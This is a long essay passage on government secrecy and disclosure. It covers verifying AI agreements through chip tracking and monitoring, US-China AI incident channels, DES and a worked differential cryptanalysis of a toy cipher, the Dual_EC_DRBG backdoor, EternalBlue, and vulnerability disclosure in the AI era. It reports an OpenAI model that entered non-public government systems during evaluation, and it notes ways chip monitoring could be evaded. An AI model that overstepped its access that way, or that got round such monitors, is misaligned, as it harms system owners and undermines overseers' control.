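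Only a state whose project is far from success therefore has a reason to prove where it stands. If proof were easy and safe to give, refusing to give it would look suspicious, much as the absence of fission papers from journals did to Flyorov. But proof is rarely so easy or safe, because showing an inspector how weak a model is might also reveal how it was made. A state may refuse only to protect its methods, and its rivals may still conclude that it is close to success.

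### Finding a hidden programme

Governments can look for a secret AI project by watching for large new buildings with unusual supplies of power and cooling, tracking chip sales, and noticing when well-known researchers stop speaking at conferences. Flyorov's method of looking for a halt in publications would work less well now than in 1942, because AI companies already keep many training methods private and use some models only internally. The disappearance of several leading researchers from public view at once might still be a sign of a secret project.

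Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, recommend tracking advanced AI chips rather than searching for secret data centres, which may be difficult to detect. Only a few companies can make these chips, so monitors could count the chips at the factory and then check where they go. Scher and Thiergart think inspectors might have to watch even fairly small data centres, because developers can split a training run among many sites, and several groups of about 5,000 chips could work together.

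Inspectors could start now by visiting data centres, counting chips and installing cameras, if the host country allowed it. Later, chips could report their own location. A server would send a chip a message and time the reply. No signal travels faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so a reply within 10 milliseconds would mean the chip was within 1,500 kilometres, since the signal has to travel both ways. The owner could delay a reply to make the chip seem farther away, but could not make it seem nearer. Each chip would sign its replies with a secret key. The scheme's weakness is that someone who extracted the key could reply from another place.

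Monitors would also want to know what the chips are doing, which they probably can't learn from power use alone, at least when a well-resourced state is trying to hide something. Scher and Thiergart are more hopeful about limiting the connections between groups of chips. Chips that train a model together must constantly exchange huge amounts of data, whereas a finished model only has to send out its answers. A group of 128 chips with fast links to each other and a slow link to the outside could therefore serve users but hardly take part in a large training run elsewhere.

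Two governments could also test each other's models on protected hardware that runs only programs both have approved and keeps the weights hidden. This would let a state show how capable a model is without revealing how it was made. The test would not reveal a stronger model that the state had not submitted. Scher and Thiergart expect interviews and protected channels for whistleblowers to help with this problem, since people who work on a project may know things that counting chips cannot show. Most of the technical methods still needed years of development when they wrote, and all of them depend on some cooperation from the inspected country.

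### What the United States and China have agreed to share

The two governments have agreed to much less than this. In September 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed an alert system for AI incidents to Chinese officials in New York and kept chip export controls out of the talks, according to Stanciuc's *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (2026). Days later, after President Xi Jinping's visit to Washington, both governments announced a regular dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both official texts, in which the governments promise to "exchange views on risks and benefits". The texts are nearly identical, except that the White House calls the technology "super intelligence" and the Chinese State Council calls it AI. The countries also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications,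 according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026).

In November Bessent said more about what the United States wanted. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that the two sides would share methods of testing models, and that either could quickly alert the other to a serious incident. EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models* adds that he wanted to discuss how to assess advanced models before deployment and keep them under human oversight. China's public summary did not list these subjects.

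Neither government has announced that it will let the other inspect data centres, count chips or test unreleased models. The arrangement may help with accidents, but it gives neither side much evidence of whether the other has a secret project. Sharing test methods is probably the easiest first step, because a government can explain how to check whether a model helps build weapons without revealing its own models' scores. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution also suggests starting with limited technical exchanges that leave out sensitive details, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear*.

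It is also unclear when either side would have to use the alert channel. In September, Berkowitz (2026) pointed out in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that nobody had said which incidents would count or what a notification would contain. By mid-November the governments had still not published a threshold, said who would staff the channel, or explained what should happen after an alert. Christopher LaRoche warned in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that without shared criteria one country might mistake a technical accident for an attack.

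An incident in June 2026 shows how this could happen. During internal training and evaluation at OpenAI, a model entered non-public parts of an Australian government service for Medicare statistics. OpenAI reported no evidence that the model had reached individual patients' records. If the computers had belonged to a Chinese ministry, its security staff would have seen an intrusion from an American company and might well have suspected the American government. A prompt alert could have prevented the misunderstanding, but China would also have learned from it that an American model could get into such systems. A government that wanted to hide that ability would have a reason to say nothing and hope that nobody had noticed.

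## Differential cryptanalysis and the Data Encryption Standard

The National Security Agency (NSA) breaks other countries' ciphers and also protects American communications. Landau (2014) notes in *Under the Radar* that the second job has attracted much less attention. The two jobs conflict when the agency learns of a weakness that many ciphers share. If it explains the weakness, American banks can protect themselves, but so can the foreign ministries whose messages the agency reads.

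The Data Encryption Standard (DES) began as a cipher that IBM developed for cash machines. A bank wanted to stop thieves from recording the message that authorises a withdrawal and replaying it to the machine. The National Bureau of Standards needed a cipher for unclassified government data, and it adopted IBM's design as DES in 1977. According to *Data Encryption Standard*, a history by the bureau's successor, NIST, the bureau wanted a cipher whose security depended only on keeping the key secret. It therefore published every step of DES, but IBM kept back the reasons for some of them.

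### Breaking a toy cipher

The missing reasons concerned differential cryptanalysis, an attack that uses pairs of messages that differ in a chosen way. A toy cipher shows how it works. Each message and each of the three secret keys is four binary digits long. The cipher flips the message's digits wherever the first key has a 1, then replaces the result using a lookup table. It flips digits according to the second key, applies the same table, and finally flips digits according to the third key.

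The table is public. These are its sixteen entries, arranged so that the two inputs in each row are opposite in every digit:

| Inputs | Outputs | Where the outputs differ |
|---|---|---|
| 0000, 1111 | 1101, 0000 | first, second and fourth digits |
| 0001, 1110 | 0100, 1001 | first, second and fourth digits |
| 0010, 1101 | 0111, 0011 | second digit |
| 0011, 1100 | 0010, 0110 | second digit |
| 0100, 1011 | 1011, 1111 | second digit |
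| 0101, 1010 | 1100, 1000 | second digit |
| 0110, 1001 | 1010, 1110 | second digit |
| 0111, 1000 | 0001, 0101 | second digit |

Two different outputs can differ in fifteen ways, but here one of those ways occurs in six rows out of eight.

Suppose an attacker can make the cipher's owner encrypt any messages the attacker chooses, and submits 0110 and 1001. The first key flips the same digits in both, so they still differ in every digit when they reach the table, whatever the key is. The table's outputs therefore probably differ only in the second digit, and the second key doesn't change which digits differ.

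The second use of the table scrambles this pattern. To recover it, the attacker guesses the third key, reverses the last two steps for both messages, and checks whether the results differ only in the second digit. With the right guess, this happens for six of the eight pairs of opposites. If the second key is 0110, for example, no wrong guess produces the pattern for more than three pairs. The attacker finds the third key by testing 16 possibilities, whereas trying every combination of the three keys could take 4,096 attempts. The rest of the cipher is then easier to break.

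### What IBM knew

DES encrypts 64 bits at a time in sixteen rounds, each of which uses eight tables called S-boxes. Coppersmith (1994), a member of IBM's design team, reveals in *The Data Encryption Standard (DES) and its strength against attacks* that the team knew about differential cryptanalysis by 1974. They called it the "T attack" and chose the tables to resist it. One rule was that, of the 32 pairs of inputs to a table that differ in a given way, no more than 8 could produce the same output difference. Other rules forced a small difference to spread to more tables in the following rounds.

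These rules work because the attacker needs a chain of predictions to all come true. The best pattern for attacking DES repeats every two rounds, with a chance of about 1 in 234 each time. An attacker who has to predict twelve rounds needs it to repeat six times in a row, which happens about once in 160 trillion attempts. The attack on full DES is therefore impractical, because the bank's own machine would have to encrypt about 160 trillion messages chosen by the attacker.

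After discussing the matter with the NSA, IBM kept its design rules for DES secret. Coppersmith explains that publishing them would have revealed differential cryptanalysis, which worked against many ciphers, and so would "weaken the competitive advantage the United States enjoyed over other countries". The secret lasted about sixteen years. In 1990, *Differential Cryptanalysis of DES-like Cryptosystems*, by the Israeli cryptographers Biham and Shamir, described a method that could break a version of DES shortened to eight rounds in a few minutes on a personal computer. They had independently discovered what IBM had kept secret, which security researchers call a rediscovery. They also found that small changes to DES made it much weaker.

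### Who gained from the silence

The tables in DES resisted differential cryptanalysis, so they protected banks and other users from the attack without their knowing it. The NSA recommended DES to the Federal Reserve for transferring funds.

Designers of other ciphers got no such help. In 1987 the Japanese telephone company NTT published FEAL, a cipher meant to be faster than DES. Within a year a researcher had broken its first version by comparing pairs of related messages. In *Differential cryptanalysis of the data encryption standard*, Biham and Shamir applied the technique to several other designs, including LOKI, Khafre and Lucifer, the IBM cipher that DES was developed from. Schneier (2013), in *The NSA's Cryptographic Capabilities*, recalls that the technique broke various academic and commercial ciphers "that we all thought secure".

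The American advantage consisted of being able to break ciphers that other people trusted, so leaving their users vulnerable was partly the purpose of the secrecy. If Soviet codebreakers had also found the technique, which the NSA could not easily know, silence would have preserved much less of an advantage while leaving Western companies exposed.

Keeping the technique secret was easier to justify in 1975 than in 1988. *Keeping Secrets* (Stanford Magazine, 2014) reports that when Admiral Bobby Inman became the NSA's director in 1977, he thought the main buyers of encryption were governments, followed by drug dealers. By the late 1980s, companies were designing ciphers for ordinary customers, so secrecy could harm more people. There is no sign that IBM or the NSA had set a date for reconsidering it.

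Outsiders also could not check whether the design rules were good enough, because the rules were secret. In the early 1990s Mitsuru Matsui developed linear cryptanalysis, which needed less text than the differential attack. Coppersmith acknowledges that a stricter version of one rule would have made DES more resistant to it. Academics might have suggested the stricter version if they had seen the rules in 1977. Even without it, DES was strong enough that Matsui's attack was impractical.

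### The short key

Critics wrongly suspected that the unexplained tables contained a trap door, a hidden weakness that only the NSA could use. But the NSA had worked to weaken DES by shortening its key. IBM had planned a key of 64 binary digits, or bits, the NSA wanted 48, and they settled on 56. Each bit removed halves the number of possible keys, so removing eight bits made it 256 times easier to search through them all.

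The agency disagreed internally about whether to help with a public cipher. According to *American Cryptology during the Cold War, 1945-1989* (Johnson, 1998), a partly declassified NSA history, one side argued that protecting one's own communications matters more in the long run than reading the enemy's. After the agency decided to help, officials still looked for ways to limit the damage to codebreaking. They hoped that a single influential standard would drive out competing ciphers and leave fewer to worry about. Inman later said that the aim had been to protect people and companies from competitors, but not from a country making a dedicated effort to break the code.

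This policy assumed that only a few governments could afford such an effort. At a government workshop in 1976, most participants thought that a machine for trying every DES key would cost $10 million to $12 million, take years to build, and then need six months to ten years for the search. In 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, an American civil liberties group, built one for less than $250,000. It found a key in 56 hours after trying about a quarter of the possibilities. At that speed it could have searched all the keys of 48 bits, the length IBM had resisted, in under an hour. Searching all the 64-bit keys, which were eight bits longer than the ones IBM settled for, would have taken about six and a half years.

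Martin Hellman, a Stanford cryptographer who had campaigned for a longer key, writes in *Cybersecurity, Nuclear Security, Alan Turing, and Illogical Logic* that one would have let foreign governments, criminals and terrorists hide from the NSA. He was in effect arguing with an agency that had a real reason for wanting a short key but would not state it. In 1979 Inman publicly called the allegation that the NSA had tampered with DES to weaken it "totally false", a denial that was true of the tables but at best misleading about the key.

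### Public-key cryptography

British signals intelligence kept an even more useful idea secret. Public-key cryptography gives each person two keys, one public and one private. Anyone can encrypt a message with the public key, but only the holder of the private key can read it, so strangers can communicate securely without first meeting to agree on a key. James Ellis of GCHQ, the successor to the Government Code and Cypher School, realized in 1970 that this was possible. His colleague Clifford Cocks found a practical method in 1973.

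Whitfield Diffie and Hellman published the idea in 1976, and three researchers at MIT published a method essentially like Cocks's the following year, so secrecy had delayed public knowledge by only a few years. GCHQ said nothing until December 1997, a few weeks after Ellis died. For most of those two decades, its silence protected only the fact that British codebreakers had found the method first. Inman claimed that the NSA had known of public-key cryptography a decade before Diffie and Hellman, but CSL's *Nuclear Weapons, Permissive Action Links, and the History of Public Key Cryptography* quotes the computer scientist Steven Bellovin as saying that Inman offered no evidence.

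The NSA regarded the Diffie-Hellman technique as classified, although it accepted that Diffie and Hellman had developed it without classified material. Inman's staff drafted a bill that would have let a government board restrict sensitive cryptographic work for up to five years, with prison for violators, but it had no chance in Congress. He then persuaded researchers to submit papers voluntarily for review before publication, much as Breit had done with fission. The arrangement lasted about a decade, until cryptography had too many uses to control. Inman later said that foreign encryption had spread more slowly than he feared, and that with hindsight he would have asked how quickly strong encryption could reach American companies.

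### The Dual_EC_DRBG standard

In 2006 the bureau's successor, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), approved a random-number generator called Dual_EC_DRBG. Computers need unpredictable numbers to make keys, so anyone who can predict those numbers can read messages encrypted with those keys. The NSA had written and promoted the generator, but the public didn't know the extent of its influence.

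The generator relied on two published points on a mathematical curve, *P* and *Q*. At each step it combined a secret number *s* with *Q* to produce its output, and with *P* to produce its next secret number. If someone had chosen the points so that *P* = *dQ*, and kept *d*, they could work out the point *sQ* from the output and multiply it by *d*. The result is *sP*, which gives the next secret number and therefore all later output. Without *d*, the calculation is impractical.

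In 2007, two Microsoft researchers showed that a back door was possible, but they could not show that anyone held *d*. The standard did not explain where *Q* came from. In September 2013, documents leaked by Edward Snowden indicated that the NSA had deliberately weakened a standard, and NIST soon advised against using the generator. Landau points out that the NSA was also working in the same decade to provide the public with secure systems. After 2013, its honest advice was harder to believe. Several American allies opposed making two NSA ciphers an international standard, partly because they no longer trusted the agency.

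An outsider can also take over a back door. In 2012 an intruder replaced *Q* in firewalls made by Juniper Networks, an American company, probably to read the traffic they protected. Juniper discovered the change three years later.

### Telling a protective secret from a harmful one

An outsider could see unexplained tables in DES in 1977 and an unexplained constant in Dual_EC_DRBG in 2007. In both cases the NSA was involved and someone was withholding information. Outsiders could infer little from the secrecy alone about whether either design was safe.

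The structure of Dual_EC_DRBG was itself a reason for suspicion, because one party could hold a number that gave it access and that nobody else could feasibly find. A cautious user could reject such a design without proving that anyone had the number. Designers can avoid this suspicion by deriving their constants from a public procedure that leaves them no choice. IBM couldn't do this with DES because the cipher's tables had to meet special conditions, so outsiders could confirm IBM's good faith only after discovering differential cryptanalysis themselves.

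Someone with access to the secret can also check it on the public's behalf. Senate staff interviewed people at the NSA and IBM and studied private papers. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Unclassified Summary* (1978) correctly reported that the NSA had not tampered with the algorithm. It also disclosed that the NSA had convinced IBM that a smaller key was sufficient, but not that the agency had wanted an even smaller one. Many academics remained suspicious. They might have more readily accepted the verdict of a cryptographer they trusted who was sworn to secrecy but free to say whether the hidden reasons made DES stronger or weaker.

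Kant's publicity test separates the two cases fairly well. A government could announce that it sometimes strengthens standards without explaining how, and people would still use them, but it could hardly announce that it recommends standards with a back door only it knows about. In 1993 the Clinton administration openly proposed a related idea, the Clipper chip, which encrypted telephone calls but left copies of the keys with government agencies for use under court order. Almost all of the 320 public comments were hostile. The FBI bought 9,000 of the telephones to start the market, and fewer than 8,000 others were sold.

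## EternalBlue and the rules for disclosing software flaws

Intelligence agencies can also exploit flaws that programmers make by accident. EternalBlue, an NSA hacking tool, used such a flaw in the part of Microsoft Windows that shares files and printers over a network. An attacker could take control of a computer by sending it a few malformed messages, without its user clicking on anything. The flaw was a zero-day, meaning that Microsoft did not know about it and had no fix.

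The NSA used EternalBlue for more than five years, according to a Washington Post report, *NSA officials worried about the day its potent hacking tool would get loose* (2017). Former employees recalled marvelling at its power and worrying about the damage it could do if it got out. Some officials discussed whether the flaw was so dangerous that they should tell Microsoft, but the agency kept it secret. Unnamed officials later defended this as necessary for foreign intelligence, SC Magazine reported.

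In August 2016 a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers began publishing NSA hacking tools, starting with some that attacked network equipment from companies such as Cisco and Fortinet. Investigators soon came to suspect that an NSA operative had carelessly left the tools on a computer outside the agency, according to Fortune (2016). They doubted that a leaker like Edward Snowden had taken them or that Russia had broken into the agency's headquarters. Nobody has publicly established how the group got the tools.

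The NSA warned Microsoft about the flaw after learning that someone had stolen EternalBlue (Goodin, *Fearing Shadow Brokers Leak NSA Reported Critical Flaw To Microsoft*). Microsoft released a fix on 14 March 2017, but the agency did not tell the public how serious the flaw was. The Shadow Brokers published EternalBlue on 14 April. On 12 May, 59 days after the fix, attackers used it to spread WannaCry, a program that encrypted a computer's files and demanded a ransom for them. The American and British governments later blamed North Korea for the attack.

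### The damage

WannaCry copied itself from computer to computer. The National Audit Office's *Investigation* (2017), a report by Britain's public spending watchdog, counts more than 200,000 affected computers in at least 100 countries, and other estimates exceed 300,000. Britain's National Health Service (NHS) was badly hit, though the attackers had not specifically aimed at it. According to Tripwire, the attack disrupted 81 of the 236 trusts that run hospitals and other services in England, and infected 603 other NHS organisations, including 595 family doctors' practices. The National Audit Office reported an estimate of more than 19,000 cancelled NHS appointments.

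The WannaCry attack might have been worse if a security researcher had not found a way to stop the program that evening. The program tried to contact a certain web address before doing anything else, and shut down if it got an answer. Nobody owned the address, so the researcher registered it.

Five months later, the health department still did not know what the disruption had cost, according to Public Finance's *NHS ‘did not heed warnings’ before WannaCry ransomeware attack* (2017). The department later estimated the cost at about £92 million. In June 2017, a more destructive program called NotPetya also used EternalBlue, along with other methods of spreading. An American official put its total damage at more than $10 billion.

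Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, blamed governments for stockpiling flaws and compared the theft to the American military "having some of its Tomahawk missiles stolen" (Fortune, 2017). But others were also at fault. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *NHS and Government to Blame for WannaCry, Says NAO*, officials had warned hospitals in 2014 to stop using Windows XP, and NHS Digital had told them in March and April to install the fix. Hospitals that ignored the March and April instructions might also have ignored earlier ones if the NSA had disclosed the flaw sooner.

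Still, if the NSA had told Microsoft in 2012, the fix would have had five years to spread. Computers running Windows XP would also have received it in regular updates, because Microsoft supported XP until 2014. In March 2017 those computers got no free fix, and Microsoft released one only the day after WannaCry struck. But the NSA would have lost five years of intelligence, and outsiders can't judge what that was worth.

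Losing EternalBlue also carried a different danger from losing Ultra. If the Germans had changed Enigma, the Allies would have lost a source of intelligence, but the Germans would not have gained a weapon. When the NSA lost control of EternalBlue, criminals and hostile states could use it against anyone who had not installed the fix. In Axelrod and Iliev's model, losing a secret means giving up only its future uses, but the holder of a software flaw should also count the harm that others could do with it.

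### How coordinated disclosure works

Private researchers who find flaws have argued since the 1990s about whom to tell. Many reported them quietly to the vendor, the company that makes the software, but vendors often did nothing as long as the public didn't know, and some threatened to sue. Other researchers turned to full disclosure, publishing everything they knew on mailing lists such as Bugtraq. This embarrassed vendors into writing fixes and let users protect themselves, but it taught attackers how to use the flaws. Scott Culp, a security manager at Microsoft, called full disclosure "information anarchy" in 2001.

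Secrecy works best if the vendor is diligent and nobody else has found the flaw, while full disclosure makes more sense if attackers already know about it. A finder usually can't tell which is the case. Coordinated disclosure is a compromise in which the finder keeps the secret for a limited time.

The finder first reports the flaw privately, usually with a small program that demonstrates it. The vendor confirms the flaw, then writes and tests a fix. If other companies use the same code, somebody has to tell them too, and everyone agrees to keep the flaw secret until a set day. The vendor then releases the fix with a notice describing the danger in general terms. The finder publishes the details later, so others can check the fix and learn from the mistake. If the vendor misses the deadline, the finder publishes anyway.

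A go-between can help when the two sides don't trust each other or when many companies are involved. The CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University has played this role for decades. Sridhar, Householder and colleagues (2021), in *Cybersecurity Information Sharing*, studied the metadata of 434,000 emails that had passed through the center since 1993.

The deadline gives vendors a reason to act, but publishing an unfixed flaw can harm users who did nothing to cause the delay. The arrangement also assumes that somebody can fix the flaw. That isn't true of some old devices, and no single vendor can patch a weakness in the mathematics of a cipher.

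### Project Zero's 90 days

Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in widely used software, made the 90-day deadline well known. Google Project Zero (2019) explained that it could not know whether an attacker had already found a flaw it reported, but that this happened often enough to justify some urgency.

In 2021 Google Project Zero began giving users extra time to install fixes. Under its *90+30 policy*, a vendor had 90 days to release a fix, and the team published the details of the flaw 30 days after the release. If the vendor had no fix by day 90, the team published the details that day, unless the vendor could promise a fix within another 14 days. When attackers were already using a flaw, the vendor had seven days instead of 90. ITPro's *Google's Project Zero trials 120 day disclosure window for new software flaws* reported that the team hoped to shorten the 90-day deadline,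 perhaps to 60 days. The deadline was still 90 days in 2025.

In July 2025 the team started a trial to speed up repairs that pass through several companies. Willis (2025) pointed out that when one company sends a fix to another, users remain exposed until they can download and install it. A chip maker might repair its code months before phones with the chip receive the update. The team therefore began announcing the vendor, the product and the deadline within about a week of reporting a flaw, but nothing else about the flaw. Schneier (2025), in *Google Project Zero Changes Its Disclosure Policy*, had "mixed feelings" about the change.

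Google Project Zero's *Reporting Transparency*, the public list from this trial, shows how long vendors take to fix flaws. On 3 November 2026, it included 57 flaws fixed that year, with a median repair time of 42 days. Vendors fixed 19 within 30 days and took more than 90 days on only three. The developers of FreeType, a program for drawing text on screens, fixed each of four flaws within four days, while Samsung's chip division took about three months to fix each of two. Six other flaws were overdue, five of them in Google's own Android and Pixel products.

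### Who decides for the American government

American agencies that find a flaw are supposed to submit it to the Vulnerabilities Equities Process, in which several parts of the government decide whether to tell the vendor or keep the flaw secret for use in spying, police work or military operations. The process dates from about 2010, but the public heard little about it until 2014, when people asked whether the NSA had known of Heartbleed, a serious flaw in the widely used encryption software OpenSSL. The agency denied that it had. There seems to be no public record of whether EternalBlue went through the process.

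In November 2017, six months after WannaCry, the White House published a charter, the *Vulnerabilities Equities Policy and Process for the United States Government* (2017). It sets a presumption that agencies will disclose flaws "absent a demonstrable overriding interest" in using them. Sauter (2017), in *Document*, reproduces the statement that accompanied the charter.

A White House official directs the process, and the NSA provides its secretariat. The review board has members from the departments of the Treasury, State, Justice, Homeland Security, Energy, Defense and Commerce, as well as the CIA, the budget office and the office of the Director of National Intelligence. The FBI takes part through Justice, and the NSA through Defense. Pozen's point about what sorts of people know a secret applies here, because Treasury or Commerce officials are more likely than spies to think about banks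 and software companies. But no vendor or independent outsider has a vote, and the health department has no regular seat.

An agency submits a flaw with a recommendation, and the other members have five working days to say whether they agree. If the members can't agree, the board votes, and the losing side can appeal to the National Security Council. If the board decides to disclose a flaw, the government should normally tell the vendor within seven working days. The board reconsiders each flaw it withholds at least once a year.

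Under the charter, the board must consider how widely people use the product, how much damage an attacker could do, how likely others are to discover or acquire the flaw, and whether users would install a fix. It must also consider how valuable the flaw is for intelligence, law enforcement or military operations, whether the agency could achieve the same result another way, and how the decision might affect relations with companies and foreign governments. The charter gives these criteria no weights. The risk to users would have strongly favored disclosing EternalBlue, while its operational value would have strongly favored keeping it secret, so different boards applying the charter could have reached opposite decisions.

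The exemptions may matter as much as the criteria. Agreements with foreign governments or private companies can restrict what the board may decide, and some sensitive operations get special treatment. In 2016, before the charter, the FBI paid an outside company to unlock an iPhone used by a gunman in San Bernardino, California. The bureau said it had not bought the technical details and so had nothing to submit for review. If agencies can avoid the process by buying a tool without the technical details, they have a reason to buy tools rather than search for flaws themselves.

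The government publishes little about its decisions. In 2015 the NSA said it had disclosed 91 per cent of the flaws that had gone through its internal review. This figure doesn't show how serious the remaining 9 per cent were, or how long the agency had used the disclosed flaws before revealing them. Congress has required annual reports since 2019. An unclassified summary for 2023 listed 39 disclosures, ten of them made after the board reconsidered flaws from earlier years. It did not give the number of flaws withheld, so outsiders cannot calculate what share the government keeps secret.

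The 2017 charter is apparently still the latest public version. It comes closer to Thompson's standard of second-order publicity than anything that governed EternalBlue in 2012, because citizens can now read and criticise the rules for keeping such secrets, although they still can't tell how officials apply them.

### How often others find the same flaw

The charter's question about discovery by others depends partly on how often flaws are rediscovered, which researchers have tried to measure. Ablon and Bogart (2017), in *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, a RAND Corporation study, obtained records of 207 exploits from a private group that developed them between 2002 and 2016. They imagined an organisation that checks its stock once a year and discards every exploit whose flaw someone else has made public. In the median year, it would have discarded 5.76 per cent. Over the whole 14 years, other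 people disclosed about 40 per cent of the flaws.

Herr, Schneier and Morris (2017), in *Taking Stock*, instead used reports that vendors and open-source projects received about flaws in Chrome, Firefox, Android and OpenSSL. They counted a rediscovery when two separate parties reported the same flaw, and mostly limited the data to flaws rated high or critical. According to Naked Security, the first version of the paper gave a rediscovery rate of 15 to 20 per cent a year, based on more than 4,300 flaws.

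That range is still widely quoted, but it was too high. Within weeks, Herr and Schneier (2017) acknowledged in *What You See Is What You Get* that the duplicates counted for Chrome mistakenly included reports from Google's own automatic testing system and cases where one person had reported the same flaw twice. In the revised paper, 340 of 2,679 flaws had duplicates, or 12.7 per cent. The rate was 10.8 per cent for Chrome, 14 per cent for Firefox and 21.9 per cent for Android. It was only 3.5 per cent for OpenSSL, but that was two flaws out of 57, and the project's records didn't show that two groups had found Heartbleed.

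Small differences in the yearly rate of rediscovery compound over time. If the chance of rediscovery is *r* each year, the chance that a flaw goes five years without being rediscovered is (1 − *r*)⁵.

| Yearly rate | Where it comes from | Still undiscovered after five years |
|---|---|---|
| 5.7% | Ablon and Bogart, median year | 75% |
| 12.7% | Herr and colleagues, revised | 51% |
| 15% | Herr and colleagues, first version, low end | 44% |
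| 20% | Herr and colleagues, first version, high end | 33% |

The 75 per cent in the first row is hard to reconcile with the rest of the RAND study. Ablon and Bogart also followed 127 of the exploits individually, and estimated that half would lose their secrecy within 5.07 years. They put the average life at 6.9 years, which in their statistical model implies a yearly risk of losing secrecy of about 13.5 per cent. The median year probably understates the risk because it gives no extra weight to years when many flaws became public at once. The yearly stock also included exploits of uncertain status, which the lifetime analysis left out. So the two studies disagree much less than their best-known figures suggest.

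They measure different things, though. The RAND exploits came from professionals looking for flaws to use in attacks, who may have looked in places or used methods that others did not. The browser and phone flaws were in popular programs that many people were searching at once, often for rewards and with similar automatic tools, which makes those people more likely to find the same flaws.

Herr and colleagues also stopped counting once a vendor had released a fix, since there is little to gain from reporting a flaw that is already known. For both Chrome and Android, more than 60 per cent of rediscoveries happened within a month, and only 10 of the 195 for Chrome took more than six months. Extending their yearly rate over five years therefore gives a rough guide at best.

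Neither study could count people who found a flaw and told nobody, although a government should worry about them most. Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate* notes that how often a zero-day becomes public doesn't quite measure what concerns critics of secrecy. A rival agency could have held half of the RAND exploits without affecting the results.

Suppose a flaw would let criminals do $1 billion of damage. If they have a 5.7 per cent chance of finding it each year, the expected cost of keeping it secret is $57 million a year, and at 20 per cent it is $200 million. To justify secrecy, a review board would have to think the intelligence was worth more than that. It would also have to add the risk of theft, which doesn't depend on how hard the flaw is to find.

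Using an exploit can also reveal it. In 2019 the security company Symantec reported that a hacking group others have linked to China had used versions of NSA tools since March 2016, before the Shadow Brokers published anything. Symantec thought the group might have reconstructed them after watching an NSA attack. Allied commanders had protected Ultra by giving the enemy another explanation for what he saw, but an agency that attacks a computer has to send the exploit to that computer, and a skilled victim may be able to copy it.

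### When AI finds the flaws

AI systems have made it much more likely that several people will find the same flaw. In April 2026 the security researcher Himanshu Anand reported a flaw that let people buy from an online shop without paying, and learned he was the eleventh person to report it in six weeks. The Decoder quotes him asking how many others had found it and kept quiet. This is only one case, and the flaw may have been unusually easy to find, but developers of free software have noticed the same thing. *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age* (Bagnall, 2026) quotes Clemens Lang of the open-source software company Red Hat as saying that independent groups using AI were reporting the same flaws while they were still supposed to be secret. Another participant in the discussion thought developers should treat any flaw found by AI as already public.

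Even a hint about a flaw may now be enough to find an exploit. Schneier (2026), in *AIs Compress Exploit Timeline*, quotes a programmer whose AI agents found an exploit before the fix was public, from only a rough idea of what the flaw was about. Project Zero's early announcements, which name the product but not the flaw, may therefore help attackers more than they would have in 2025.

A fix can also reveal the flaw it repairs, because an attacker can compare the old code with the new. The Decoder reports that Anand used AI to turn one set of fixes into a working exploit in 30 minutes. The professionals in the RAND study typically needed 22 days to build a reliable exploit after finding a flaw, though their exploits may have had to meet higher standards.

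On 13 November 2026 Project Zero announced that it was replacing its 90+30 rule. Silvanovich (2026), in *Policy and Disclosure*, explained that attackers could now work out a flaw from its fix almost immediately, so waiting 30 days to publish the details gave users a "false sense of secrecy". The team was also finding several flaws a week in products where it had once found a few a year, and could no longer easily negotiate with vendors over each one. On 16 November Anthropic cut its deadline from 90 days to 30 for the more serious flaws and 45 for all others (*Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines*, 2026).

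Some invented numbers show the reason for shorter deadlines. If a hostile outsider has a 1 per cent chance each week of finding a reported flaw, the chance is about 12 per cent over 90 days and 4 per cent over 30. If AI raises the weekly chance to 10 per cent, the chance rises to about 74 per cent over 90 days and 36 per cent over 30, so a vendor's delay becomes much riskier.

But a shorter deadline protects people only if vendors can meet it. On Project Zero's list, 38 of the 57 repairs took longer than 30 days. If the team had published those 38 flaws on day 30, attackers could have learned about them before there was a fix.

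Vendors also have far more flaws to deal with. *Bugmageddon?* (Hendrix and Faler, 2026) reports that more than 100,000 were publicly disclosed in 2026 by 13 November, over twice the total for 2025. Microsoft fixed a record 622 in its monthly release for July, and Bank of America brought in 1,000 contractors to patch flaws found by one Anthropic model, Claude Mythos Preview. Outages that November at Microsoft, JPMorgan Chase, the Federal Aviation Administration and the NSA suggested that hurried fixes were breaking things. Even after WannaCry, a hospital may reasonably hesitate to install an untested fix for a known flaw.

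Some people in the industry therefore resist letting the speed of AI set the timetable for disclosure. Writing for Red Hat, Fox (2026) argues in *Responsible disclosure in the age of Vulnpocalypse* that disclosure still has to depend on people and trust. OpenAI has drawn up a five-stage plan from its experience with flaws in PHP, a programming language behind many websites. The plan lets a program's maintainers decide who learns of a flaw first, according to Zorz (2026) in *AI-found bugs are expected to rise*. This seems sensible for software that a few volunteers maintain, since they know which users are most exposed and how many repairs they can manage.

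Faster rediscovery also weakens the case for government stockpiles. If the yearly rate rose to 50 per cent, only about 3 per cent of flaws would stay undiscovered for five years, which is how long the NSA used EternalBlue. Under Axelrod and Iliev's model, an agency should then use its exploits sooner, because they will not last. The public would have reason to want the flaws disclosed sooner, since criminals would be more likely to find them too. An agency with much better AI than anyone else might still find flaws that others can't, but it could keep them to itself only until its rivals had equally good models.

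## AI models announced but withheld from the public

An AI company can announce what a new model can do while withholding it from most people. Rivals and the public then know that the capability exists and roughly how strong it is, but the company decides who may use it. Companies often widen access later through staged release, giving the model to small groups first and then gradually to others.

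### GPT-2 in 2019

OpenAI made staged release well known in February 2019 with GPT-2, a model that could write several coherent paragraphs. The company published the smallest of four versions (124 million parameters) and held back the largest (1.5 billion). *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) explains that OpenAI feared people would use the larger versions to write fake news, impersonate others in emails and automate abuse on social media. OpenAI released the second version in May, the third in August and the largest in November. Meanwhile, it worked with four academic institutions, which studied questions such as how extremists might use GPT-2 and how people respond to its writing.

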